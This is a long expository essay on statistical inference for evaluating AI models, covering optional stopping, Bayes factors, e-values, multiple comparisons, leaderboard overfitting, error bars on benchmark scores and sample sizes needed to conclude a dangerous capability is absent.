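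The statistician John Pratt made the same point with a story. An engineer measures the voltage of some electron tubes, and every reading is below 100 volts. A statistician learns that the voltmeter could not have shown more than 100 and demands a new analysis. The engineer says he would have used a second meter for higher voltages, which satisfies the statistician until it turns out that the second meter was broken on the day of the measurements. The broken meter changed none of the readings, but it affects the statistician's error rates.

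An error statistician replies that the evaluator's method was bound to succeed. In one of Mayo's examples, a researcher tests after every observation and first gets a mean 1.96 standard errors from zero at the 169th. If she had planned 169 observations, her p-value would have been 0.05. Because she tested after each one, the probability of falsely rejecting the null hypothesis by that point was about 0.41. Her stopping rule therefore describes how she obtained the result, not just what she intended.

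The same problem can arise with a posterior probability. Under a flat prior, a sample mean 1.96 standard errors from zero gives a 95% credible interval that just excludes zero. As Mayo points out, a Bayesian who uses this prior and keeps sampling is certain to obtain such an interval eventually, even if the true mean is zero.

### Guarantees that survive continuous monitoring

Bayesian conclusions are reliable under optional stopping if the prior matches the frequencies in the world. Suppose a researcher knows that half of a large collection of coins are fair and the others land heads 75% of the time. She tosses each coin until the posterior probability that it is biased reaches 0.95 or she loses patience. At least 95% of the coins she labels as biased will be biased, however long she is willing to keep tossing. A flat prior on a mean does not provide this guarantee when the mean is exactly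 zero, because it assigns that value zero probability. Default priors, which researchers choose for convenience, often do not match any real frequency.

Another guarantee does not require a probability for the tested hypothesis. It applies when that hypothesis gives the data a definite probability and the researcher chooses the alternative before seeing the data. If the tested hypothesis is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. For c = 20, this is because every sequence of data that ends when the Bayes factor first reaches 20 is at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the tested hypothesis. No two of these sequences can both occur, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 under the alternative, and therefore to at most 1/20 under the tested hypothesis.

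For false rejections, this bound applies more widely than Mayo says. She describes it as restricted to two exact hypotheses, one of which must be true, but the same proof works for an alternative that spreads a prior over many values. Provided the prior adds up to 1, such an alternative also gives each sequence a definite probability. She is right, though, that the bound fails if the researcher chooses the alternative after seeing the data. When the mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor for the best-fitting alternative is 6.8, and a researcher who keeps collecting data for long enough can make this figure as large as she likes.

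An e-value generalises this idea. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the result of a $1 bet against the hypothesis. Suppose the person with the coin bets $1 against fairness, and each head multiplies her money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so she expects no profit. After 9 heads and 3 tails, her money has multiplied by 1.5^9 × 0.5^3, the likelihood ratio for 75% heads against a fair coin, and she has about $4.80.

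If she rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair when she reaches $20, her false rejection rate is at most 5%, even if she checks after every toss and stops whenever she wants. Eight heads in a row would be enough to reject. Her test has less power than one designed for exactly 12 tosses. After 12 tosses she needs 11 heads to reject, while the fixed-length test needs only 10.

Researchers can monitor intervals in a similar way. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences (2018)* gives intervals that cover the true value at every sample size simultaneously, with a stated probability. For observations with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, one such 95% interval after t observations is

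mean ± 1.7 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/0.05)) / t).

For the 100 water readings, which have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, this gives 152 ± 4.0 degrees, about twice as wide as the usual interval. Engineers who wanted to check after every reading could no longer rule out a mean of 150.

Other researchers want one report that satisfies both sides. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) propose reporting the odds of correct to incorrect rejection of a hypothesis, partly to deal with optional stopping. For the 1,000 research ideas discussed under base rates, the odds would be 80 to 45. These odds can be read as frequencies or as degrees of belief, but they still require a base rate or a prior.

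### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The 1/c bound limits false rejections of the tested hypothesis, but it does not prevent misleading evidence in favour of that hypothesis. With large samples, a Bayes factor can favour a hypothesis that a significance test rejects, a conflict known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

Suppose a model answers 5,100 of 10,000 two-choice questions correctly. If its true rate is 50%, the standard error is 50 questions, so the score is two standard errors above what guessing would give. The two-sided p-value is about 0.046, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the true rate is 50%.

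The Bayes factor here compares a rate of 50% with an alternative that spreads its prior uniformly over all rates from 0 to 100%. Under the alternative, every score from 0 to 10,000 has the same probability, 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. If the rate is 50%, the probability of exactly 5,100 correct answers is 0.00108. The Bayes factor is therefore about 11 in favour of 50%, and a Bayesian who started with even odds would be 92% sure that the model is guessing.

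For a score z standard errors from half of n questions, this Bayes factor is approximately

√(2n/π) × e^(−z²/2).

If z stays at 2, the Bayes factor in favor of a 50% success rate rises from about 1.1 for 60 correct out of 100 to 11 for 5,100 out of 10,000, and 108 for 501,000 out of a million, while the p-value hardly changes. The factor rises because two standard errors become a smaller difference in the success rate as the sample grows. A uniform alternative then puts nearly all of its probability on rates the data rule out, which are much further from 50%.

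The Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior used for the alternative hypothesis. With a uniform prior restricted to rates between 45% and 55%, the Bayes factor in favour of 50% drops from 11 to 1.1. A Bayesian who uses a uniform prior and gives no special weight to exactly 50% gets a probability of 0.98 that the rate is above 50%, which agrees with the one-sided test.

Mayo complains that giving a single value such a large prior weight makes it hard to detect small departures from it. She is right in this case, because if the true rate is 51%, the Bayes factor with the uniform alternative will favour 50% in about 83% of tests with 10,000 questions. Edwards, Lindman and Savage themselves thought that tests of an exact value were appropriate only if that value deserved special initial credence. A rate of 50% may deserve it here because guessing would produce that rate, but few success rates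 have such a natural value. The evaluator should also report how much better than guessing the model does. The claim that the rate is above 50% has a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it is above 52% has a severity of only 0.02, so even if the model isn't guessing, it is barely doing better.

### Choosing the best of many results

An evaluator can also make an error more likely by running many tests. Suppose she compares 20 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) with an earlier model, testing each at the 5% level, and none is actually better. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers this probability, but it usually remains well above 5%. Someone auditing a model for discrimination faces the same problem if she tests four measures of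 fairness on each of five characteristics.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 checkpoints each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The probability of any false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. But a one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only 37% power at the stricter level. False discovery rate methods are less strict, because they limit the expected share of false results among the positives. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the five smallest were 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, it would accept four results and Bonferroni only one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits an evaluator who wants a shortlist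 for further testing, but Bonferroni is safer if she is going to announce a single winner.

Not every search requires a correction. Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for the person who left a sample at a crime scene. Investigators already know that someone left it, and each mismatch eliminates a person, so the search makes the final match more convincing. Searching 20 checkpoints for an improvement is different because there may be no improvement to find.

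Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, measures and stopping rule before collecting the data. It lets readers work out the error rates, although an evaluator who registers 20 comparisons still has to correct for all 20. Mayo thinks it inconsistent to promote preregistration alongside Bayes factors, since a Bayes factor is the same whether the researcher chose the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. A Bayesian can reply that preregistration makes it harder to hide results, and hidden results would change the posterior. *Metascience of Pull Requests* (Recht, 2025) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who values preregistration for the science rather than for the p-values but would not make it compulsory. Recht agrees, and would insist only on stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

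Bayesians handle many comparisons with hierarchical shrinkage. They treat the checkpoints' true rates as draws from a common distribution and use all 20 scores to estimate its spread. Suppose each checkpoint attempts 400 questions, and the scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance of the scores is 9, and sampling error accounts for about 6 of that, so about a third of the variance comes from differences in the true rates. The evaluator therefore keeps a third of each checkpoint's distance from the average. A checkpoint that scored 66% gets an estimate of 62%, and the probability that it is better than average is about 0.92. That probability would be 0.99 if the evaluator analyzed the checkpoint alone with a flat prior.

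Shrinkage obeys the likelihood principle, because the other 19 scores are data about the common distribution. It also reduces the problem with the hottest outlet, where the engineers used a separate flat prior for each outlet, as if data from the others were irrelevant. Shrinkage works badly if one checkpoint is exceptional and the model assumes that all of them are similar. Readers can't apply it if the evaluator publishes only the winner's score. Publishing every score lets them apply whichever correction they prefer.

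### Are leaderboards severe tests?

Leaderboards rank competing models by their scores on a shared test set, so they select the best of many results on a large scale. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo describes discussing them with the philosopher Ben Jantzen and the computer scientist Ben Recht at an AI conference at Emory University in March 2025. Jantzen argued that repeated submissions let competitors raise their scores without improving their models, much as researchers can search for a small p-value. If so, a central practice in machine learning fails the severity requirement. Mayo answered that competitions have safeguards. They often limit submissions and decide the final ranking on a test set that competitors never see. Recht seemed unworried even when such safeguards were absent. His own theory implied that leaderboards should fail, but he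 did not see this in practice and admitted that he had no idea why.

Moritz Hardt showed that a competitor can climb a leaderboard with random guesses. She submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 public questions, the vote should score about 61% on those questions but only 50% on new ones.

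Competitors seldom seem to do anything so extreme. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, including Recht and Hardt, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, in which models adapt to the public questions in ways that fail on new ones. Mayo noticed that a paper Recht cited to her, probably this one, often reported low p-values when testing whether public and private accuracy were identical. She allowed that the differences might be small. When a test has thousands of questions, even a small difference can produce a low p-value.

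Smaller test sets are easier to overfit. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes a challenge to diagnose autism from brain images, with €10,000 in prizes, in which the analysts did overfit the public set. Another of his medical examples has a test set of only 120 cases. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best score will on average be about 7 percentage points above the true accuracy on 120 cases, but less than 1 point above it on 10,000. Test-set size may therefore explain part of Recht's puzzle, although this calculation doesn't account for competitors who deliberately exploit the scores.

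Organisers can reduce the risk by revealing less. Hardt and Avrim Blum's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) proves that with a randomised version, the leaderboard's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test questions, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for the earlier version. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related method that answers queries about the test set through a differentially private algorithm, so no answer depends much on any single test example.

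A model that wins by a margin well beyond chance on a private test set used only once has passed a fairly severe test of the claim that it will do better on new questions of the same kind. Jantzen's other objection is that there is little reason to think that benchmark data represent the situations in which people will use the models. *The Benchmark Lottery (2021)* found that choosing different benchmark tasks can significantly change how methods compare. In the comments on Mayo's account, Christian Hennig added that researchers who introduce a new method often tune it carefully for the comparison but make hardly any effort to tune its competitors. Neither a private test set nor a significance test on the final scores would correct for that.

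## Putting error bars on a benchmark score

Most published benchmark scores have no error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites an Oxford-led review that found only 16% of 445 benchmarks used statistical tests. To do better, an evaluator has to decide which accuracy to estimate, choose a model of how the scores arose, compute an interval, compare AI models question by question, and report enough detail for readers to check the result. Bayesians and error statisticians can both follow these steps.

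### Which accuracy to estimate

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. If a model always gives the same answers, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because a different set of questions could have produced a different score.

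Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how much this matters. Let x be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, and σ² the variance of a single answer to that question. With n questions and K attempts at each, the standard error of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

√((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n),

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over the questions. For benchmark accuracy the term Var(x) drops out, because the questions are fixed.

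In Miller's example, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. If a model attempts 20 such questions ten times each, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for generalized accuracy and 2.9 for benchmark accuracy. Treating the 200 answers as if they came from separate, independent questions would give 3.5, which is wrong for both. Compared with one attempt per question, four would halve the variance of the generalized accuracy estimate, but even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

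NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most readers want to know about generalized accuracy, since they will ask the model other questions. But Miller defines it over an imaginary population, supposing that someone drew the benchmark's questions at random from an infinite, unseen collection, whereas real benchmark authors write questions or take them from exams. A Bayesian who treats the questions as interchangeable makes much the same assumption. Either kind of interval then applies to "questions like these", and the evaluator has to specify which questions those are.

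### Four intervals for one score

Suppose a model attempts 20 questions once each, and the evaluator treats them as independent draws from the population. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n).

For the model that solved 14 of 20 tasks, this gives an interval of 49.9% to 90.1%. For a model that solves all 20, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. That is too narrow, because a model with a true rate of 95% would solve all 20 in 36% of runs. With 17, 18 or 19 successes, the upper limit is above 100%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores with replacement, also gives a single point at 100% for a model that solves all 20, because every resample contains only successes.

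In 1927 Edwin Wilson fixed the problem by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed score. His interval keeps every θ for which

(score − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / n.

With a perfect score this reduces to θ ≥ n/(n + 1.96²), which for n = 20 is 20/23.84 = 0.839. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit solves θ^20 = 0.025, which gives 0.832. A Bayesian with a uniform prior has the posterior Beta(21, 1), and the lower limit solves θ^21 = 0.025, which gives 0.839.

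| Method | 95% interval for 14 of 20 | 95% interval for 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 49.9% to 90.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 48.1% to 85.5% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 45.7% to 88.1% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Uniform prior | 47.8% to 85.4% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The credible interval leaves out 100% only because the evaluator cut 2.5% of the posterior from each end. If she cut all 5% from the lower end, the interval would run from 86.7% to 100%, which makes more sense after a perfect score. For a model that solves nothing, subtracting these lower limits from 100% gives the upper limits.

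### Checking the intervals by coverage

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks, for which they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 rates from the uniform distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal level. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal level at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

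Small benchmarks are common where good questions are expensive to produce. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper, one American mathematics competition used as a benchmark had 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, had 75 tasks. Large benchmarks also yield small samples when evaluators report each category separately.

Bowyer and colleagues judged the Bayesian intervals by their coverage, which is an error-statistical criterion. But they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that served as the Bayesian prior. This mathematically guarantees that the average coverage of a 95% credible interval is exactly 95% at any sample size. The simulation could therefore provide evidence about Wilson's method, but for the Bayesian method it could only confirm that the code worked.

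A fairer test fixes the true rate. With a true rate of 95% and 20 questions, the normal interval contains the true rate in 64% of runs, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals in 92%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98%. Only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible rate, which is why its intervals are wide. Wilson and Bayesian intervals have about 95% coverage on average over many rates. That is probably enough for someone who evaluates many models, but coverage can be a little below 95% for a particular model.

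To examine their choice of distribution, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with true rates that clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, while still using the uniform prior to compute the credible intervals. When the rates clustered, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal intervals and often better.

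These checks support the uniform prior, but not Bayesian intervals in general. The evaluator who used the Beta(6, 14) prior expected a new model to resemble its developer's earlier ones. If the new model's true rate is 70%, her 95% credible interval after 20 tasks will contain that rate in only 11% of runs. She could coherently reply that she considered a rate of 70% very unlikely, and that her intervals will do well over the range of models she expected. But an outsider who doesn't share her expectations has good reason to prefer a Wilson interval or a uniform prior.

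### Questions that come in groups

All four methods assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, which add a term to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − average)(sⱼ − average).

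Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs from the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages.

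| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Roughly equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP has almost four times as many questions as MGSM but provides less than 1.5 times as much information. Even so, its clustered error bar is only about ±2.6 points. Other sources of error can matter as much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

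Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, and they need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them had poor coverage with small datasets. Only a Bayesian model of the groups did well at every size. It gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, and estimates from the data how much the groups differ. But the simulated data again came from the model that the Bayesian method assumed. The follow-up checks changed the overall rates but still drew the differences between groups from the assumed distribution. With only a handful of groups, the data provide little information about those differences, so the assumption about their distribution most needs an independent test.

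### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts at a question also form a group, so the evaluator should average them first and compute the standard error from the question averages. Some evaluators try to avoid the randomness in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied those answers are. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower setting. Suppose a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1, and Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature has replaced variation that more attempts could have averaged out with variation that only more questions can reduce. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the evaluator can use the probability the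 model gives to the correct answer as the score, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

Evaluators of reasoning and coding often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian replacement. They give each question its own uniform prior, so s successes in N attempts lead to an estimate of (s + 1)/(N + 2), and they average these estimates over all questions. This average estimates benchmark accuracy and ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores. The method also provides a formula for the uncertainty. To handle partial credit, it replaces the uniform prior with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta prior to more than two grades.

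In tests with 11 models on four mathematics competitions, the Bayesian ranking settled sooner than rankings by pass@k. On one competition, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 attempts per question on average to match the ranking after 80 attempts, compared with about 70 for pass@k. But this reference ranking used the Bayesian estimate itself, which put pass@k at a disadvantage. Someone who will run a model eight times and keep any success may reasonably care about pass@8 even if it takes longer to estimate.

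Independent uniform priors on 20 questions also imply a strong belief that a model's average accuracy is near 50%, and one attempt per question is too little data to outweigh it. If the model attempts each question once and gets them all right, the method estimates its accuracy at 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 77%. A uniform prior on the overall rate gave an interval of 84% to 99.9% for the same results. With 80 attempts at each question, all of them correct, the estimate would be 98.8%. The method is safe for ranking models, but its accuracy estimates are trustworthy only after many attempts at each question.

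### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model avoids this problem by estimating from the data how much the questions differ. NIST's version, a generalized linear mixed model, works with the logarithm of the odds of success. In its simplest form, for a model's probability p of answering a question correctly, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

where the difficulties follow a normal distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates along with everything else. It shrinks extreme estimates towards the average, as in the earlier example of the 20 checkpoints. Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. When the assumptions hold, the approach gives about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

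It also shows where the uncertainty comes from. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of AI models scored about 83% on average. One contains word problems about small tables, and in the other the models judge whether logical arguments are valid. On the word problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their performance varied more between questions. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator should therefore prioritize new questions for the word problems, while repeated attempts will help more with the arguments. On another benchmark, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or people and AI models may find different things hard.

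Evaluations of agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, have more layers, since attempts are grouped by task and tasks by subject area. They are also expensive, so each layer has few results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a Bayesian framework for such evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with other methods. Methods that ignored the layers gave biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and kind of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. A strong prior can make estimates stable without making them accurate, but the Bayesian models were also less biased on question-and-answer benchmarks.

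An error statistician can accept the distribution of difficulties because it describes frequencies in a population of questions. An evaluator can fit the statistical model without putting a prior on anything else. The Bayesian version adds priors for the evaluated models' abilities and for the spread of each layer, and these priors matter most when a layer has few members.

### Comparing two models

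Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. Suppose both attempt the same 100 questions, and A solves 70 while B solves 60. A test that uses only these totals has a two-sided p-value of 0.14. Suppose also that both models solve 55 of the questions, both fail on 25, only A solves 15, and only B solves 5. The 80 questions on which they agree contain no information about which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 20. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.041. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four possible outcomes gets a probability of 0.987 that A is better.

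Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on both a coding test and MGSM, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, but the data establish only Galleon's lead. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, and the paired 95% interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. The intervals for Dreadnought's two leads both include zero.

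For small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements before applying the normal formula. For the 100 questions, it puts A's lead between 1 and 19 points. In his simulations it had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which performed worse beyond about 125 questions. This may be because that method draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and as the data grow, fewer guesses fit well enough to count. Arawjo's result is evidence against that algorithm rather than against Bayesian comparison in general, since the uniform prior over four outcomes needs no such sampling.

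Hariri and colleagues suggest another rule, which is to declare no winner while the two models' intervals overlap. This is simple but very strict. If two independent 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, and pairing would usually make it even smaller.

An evaluator should also check beforehand whether the benchmark is large enough. Under Miller's assumptions, which include being able to read off each model's probability of a correct answer, she needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power at the 5% level. If each model instead gives one random answer per question, and the chances of success vary as in his earlier example, she needs about 3,900 questions, four times as many. If the benchmark is fixed at 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference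 she can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.5.

Even a large benchmark can leave some rankings uncertain. In a paper on the software package *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant, including the top model's 0.8-point lead. Chandrahas had only total scores and could not compare the models question by question, so he regards 3 as an upper limit. But he also had to treat the questions as independent, and the number of non-significant gaps could be higher if scores cluster by subject.

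### What to report

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error next to each score. For each pair of models, Miller suggests reporting the difference in scores, its interval and the correlation between the scores. Arawjo prefers intervals because readers tend to be overconfident when they see standard errors, which also imply a symmetry that small samples lack. For the perfect score, a sufficient report might read: "20 of 20 correct, one attempt each; 95% Wilson interval 84% to 100%, treating the questions as independent." An evaluator who reports a credible interval should also state the prior.

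Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses methods automatically and calculates nothing for fewer than 15 questions. He considered making it Bayesian, and grants that Bayesian methods suit small samples, allow prior information, and produce the kind of statement that people already wrongly read into confidence intervals. He stayed with the frequentist approach because users find priors hard to construct, some Bayesian intervals in his tests were too wide, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and many of his users expect frequentist output. Computation is a minor concern for simple benchmarks, since the slowest calculation that Bowyer and colleagues timed took a fifth of a second. His other reasons are sensible for a tool that has to work without expert supervision, but they are practical and don't show that a credible interval is the wrong thing to report. One of the intervals in evalstats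 is Bayesian, although Arawjo calls it a confidence interval for simplicity. He selected his methods by simulation, as Bowyer and colleagues did, so Bayesians and frequentists in this field largely agree on how to judge an interval.

### Errors outside the interval

An interval accounts only for the variation that its statistical model describes, which does not include bias in the score. Suppose a model saw a tenth of the test questions during training and gets all of those right, but its true rate on new questions is 60%. It will score about 64%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 65% and excludes the true rate. A larger benchmark would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Errors in the official answers also bias the score. If 5% of them are wrong, a flawless model scores 95%, and with 10,000 questions the interval excludes 100%.

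A Bayesian can include such possibilities in the model. If she thinks that anything from none to a tenth of the questions leaked, a score of 64% is compatible with true rates from 60% to 64%, however many questions there are. This range reflects her uncertainty better than the narrow interval does, but its width comes from her prior, because the scores contain no information about how many questions leaked. An error statistician would say that the test has failed its audit and would look for evidence of the leak, for example by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Writing new questions is the better course for anyone with the resources to do it.

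Evaluators can directly measure the bias of AI judges, the models that many of them use to grade answers. These judges have systematic preferences, for instance for longer answers. Arawjo gives an example with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six AI judges together agreed well with human raters, but a test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Prediction-powered inference corrects for this bias by having people grade a random sample of the answers. The evaluator subtracts the judges' average error on that sample from their average score, and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty of the correction. With 30 human grades per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31.

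No comparable correction exists for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. If a test of medical knowledge consists of exam questions, the interval describes how well the model would do on more exam questions. Finding out how well it would advise a patient who leaves out half the symptoms requires a different test.

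## Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a beginner through the production of a virus, and hope for a score of zero. Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 100 times and fails every time. These failures support a claim about how often the model would succeed under the conditions of the test, which is weaker than the claim that it cannot do the task. The evaluator needs further assumptions to say what the model could do when other people use it.

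### What 100 failures rule out

If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, it fails all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

After 100 failures and no successes, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For n failures, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this kind of bound in 1983.

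A severity assessment gives the same answer. The model had no successes in 100 attempts, and any success would have fitted the claim that its success rate is below 3% less well. If the rate were 3%, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 0.95, so the claim passes with a severity of about 0.95. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets the posterior Beta(1, 101), whose 95% upper limit is 2.9%.

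| Claim after 100 failures | Severity | Posterior probability, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 10% | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| The rate is below 3% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The rate is below 1% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| The rate is below 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The rate is below 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two approaches can disagree completely about the claim the evaluator wanted to make, that the rate is zero. For an error statistician, the claim has a severity of practically zero, because if it were false the rate might be one in a billion, and 100 attempts would almost certainly all fail anyway. But suppose a Bayesian uses a prior like Haldane's for the black ravens, with half the probability on a rate of exactly zero and the other half spread evenly over all rates. After 100 failures he is 99% sure that the model cannot do the task.

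The Bayesian is confident because he assumes that a capable model would probably succeed fairly often. If he thought that a capable model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, 100 failures would raise his probability that the model is incapable only from 50% to 52%. The error statistician's refusal to endorse "cannot" is safer here, because usually nobody knows how often a barely capable model would succeed.

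Even a low success rate per attempt may be dangerous. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. How low the threshold should be depends on how many attempts attackers will make and how much harm a success would do.

### Testing against a threshold

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. If each takes an hour, that is more than three years of running time, although she can run many at once.

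*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the problem as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, observes k successes in n independent trials, and asks whether she can conclude that the true success rate is below p₀. She tests the hypothesis that the rate is p₀ or higher, so a type 1 error means declaring a dangerous model safe. This is the right hypothesis to test, because if she tested the hypothesis that the model has no dangerous ability, she could pass the model by running too few trials to reject that hypothesis.

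For a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, she needs 299 attempts with no successes. The test then has limited power to clear models whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. If she plans 473 attempts, she can allow one success at the same error rate, and the model with a rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings lacked the statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

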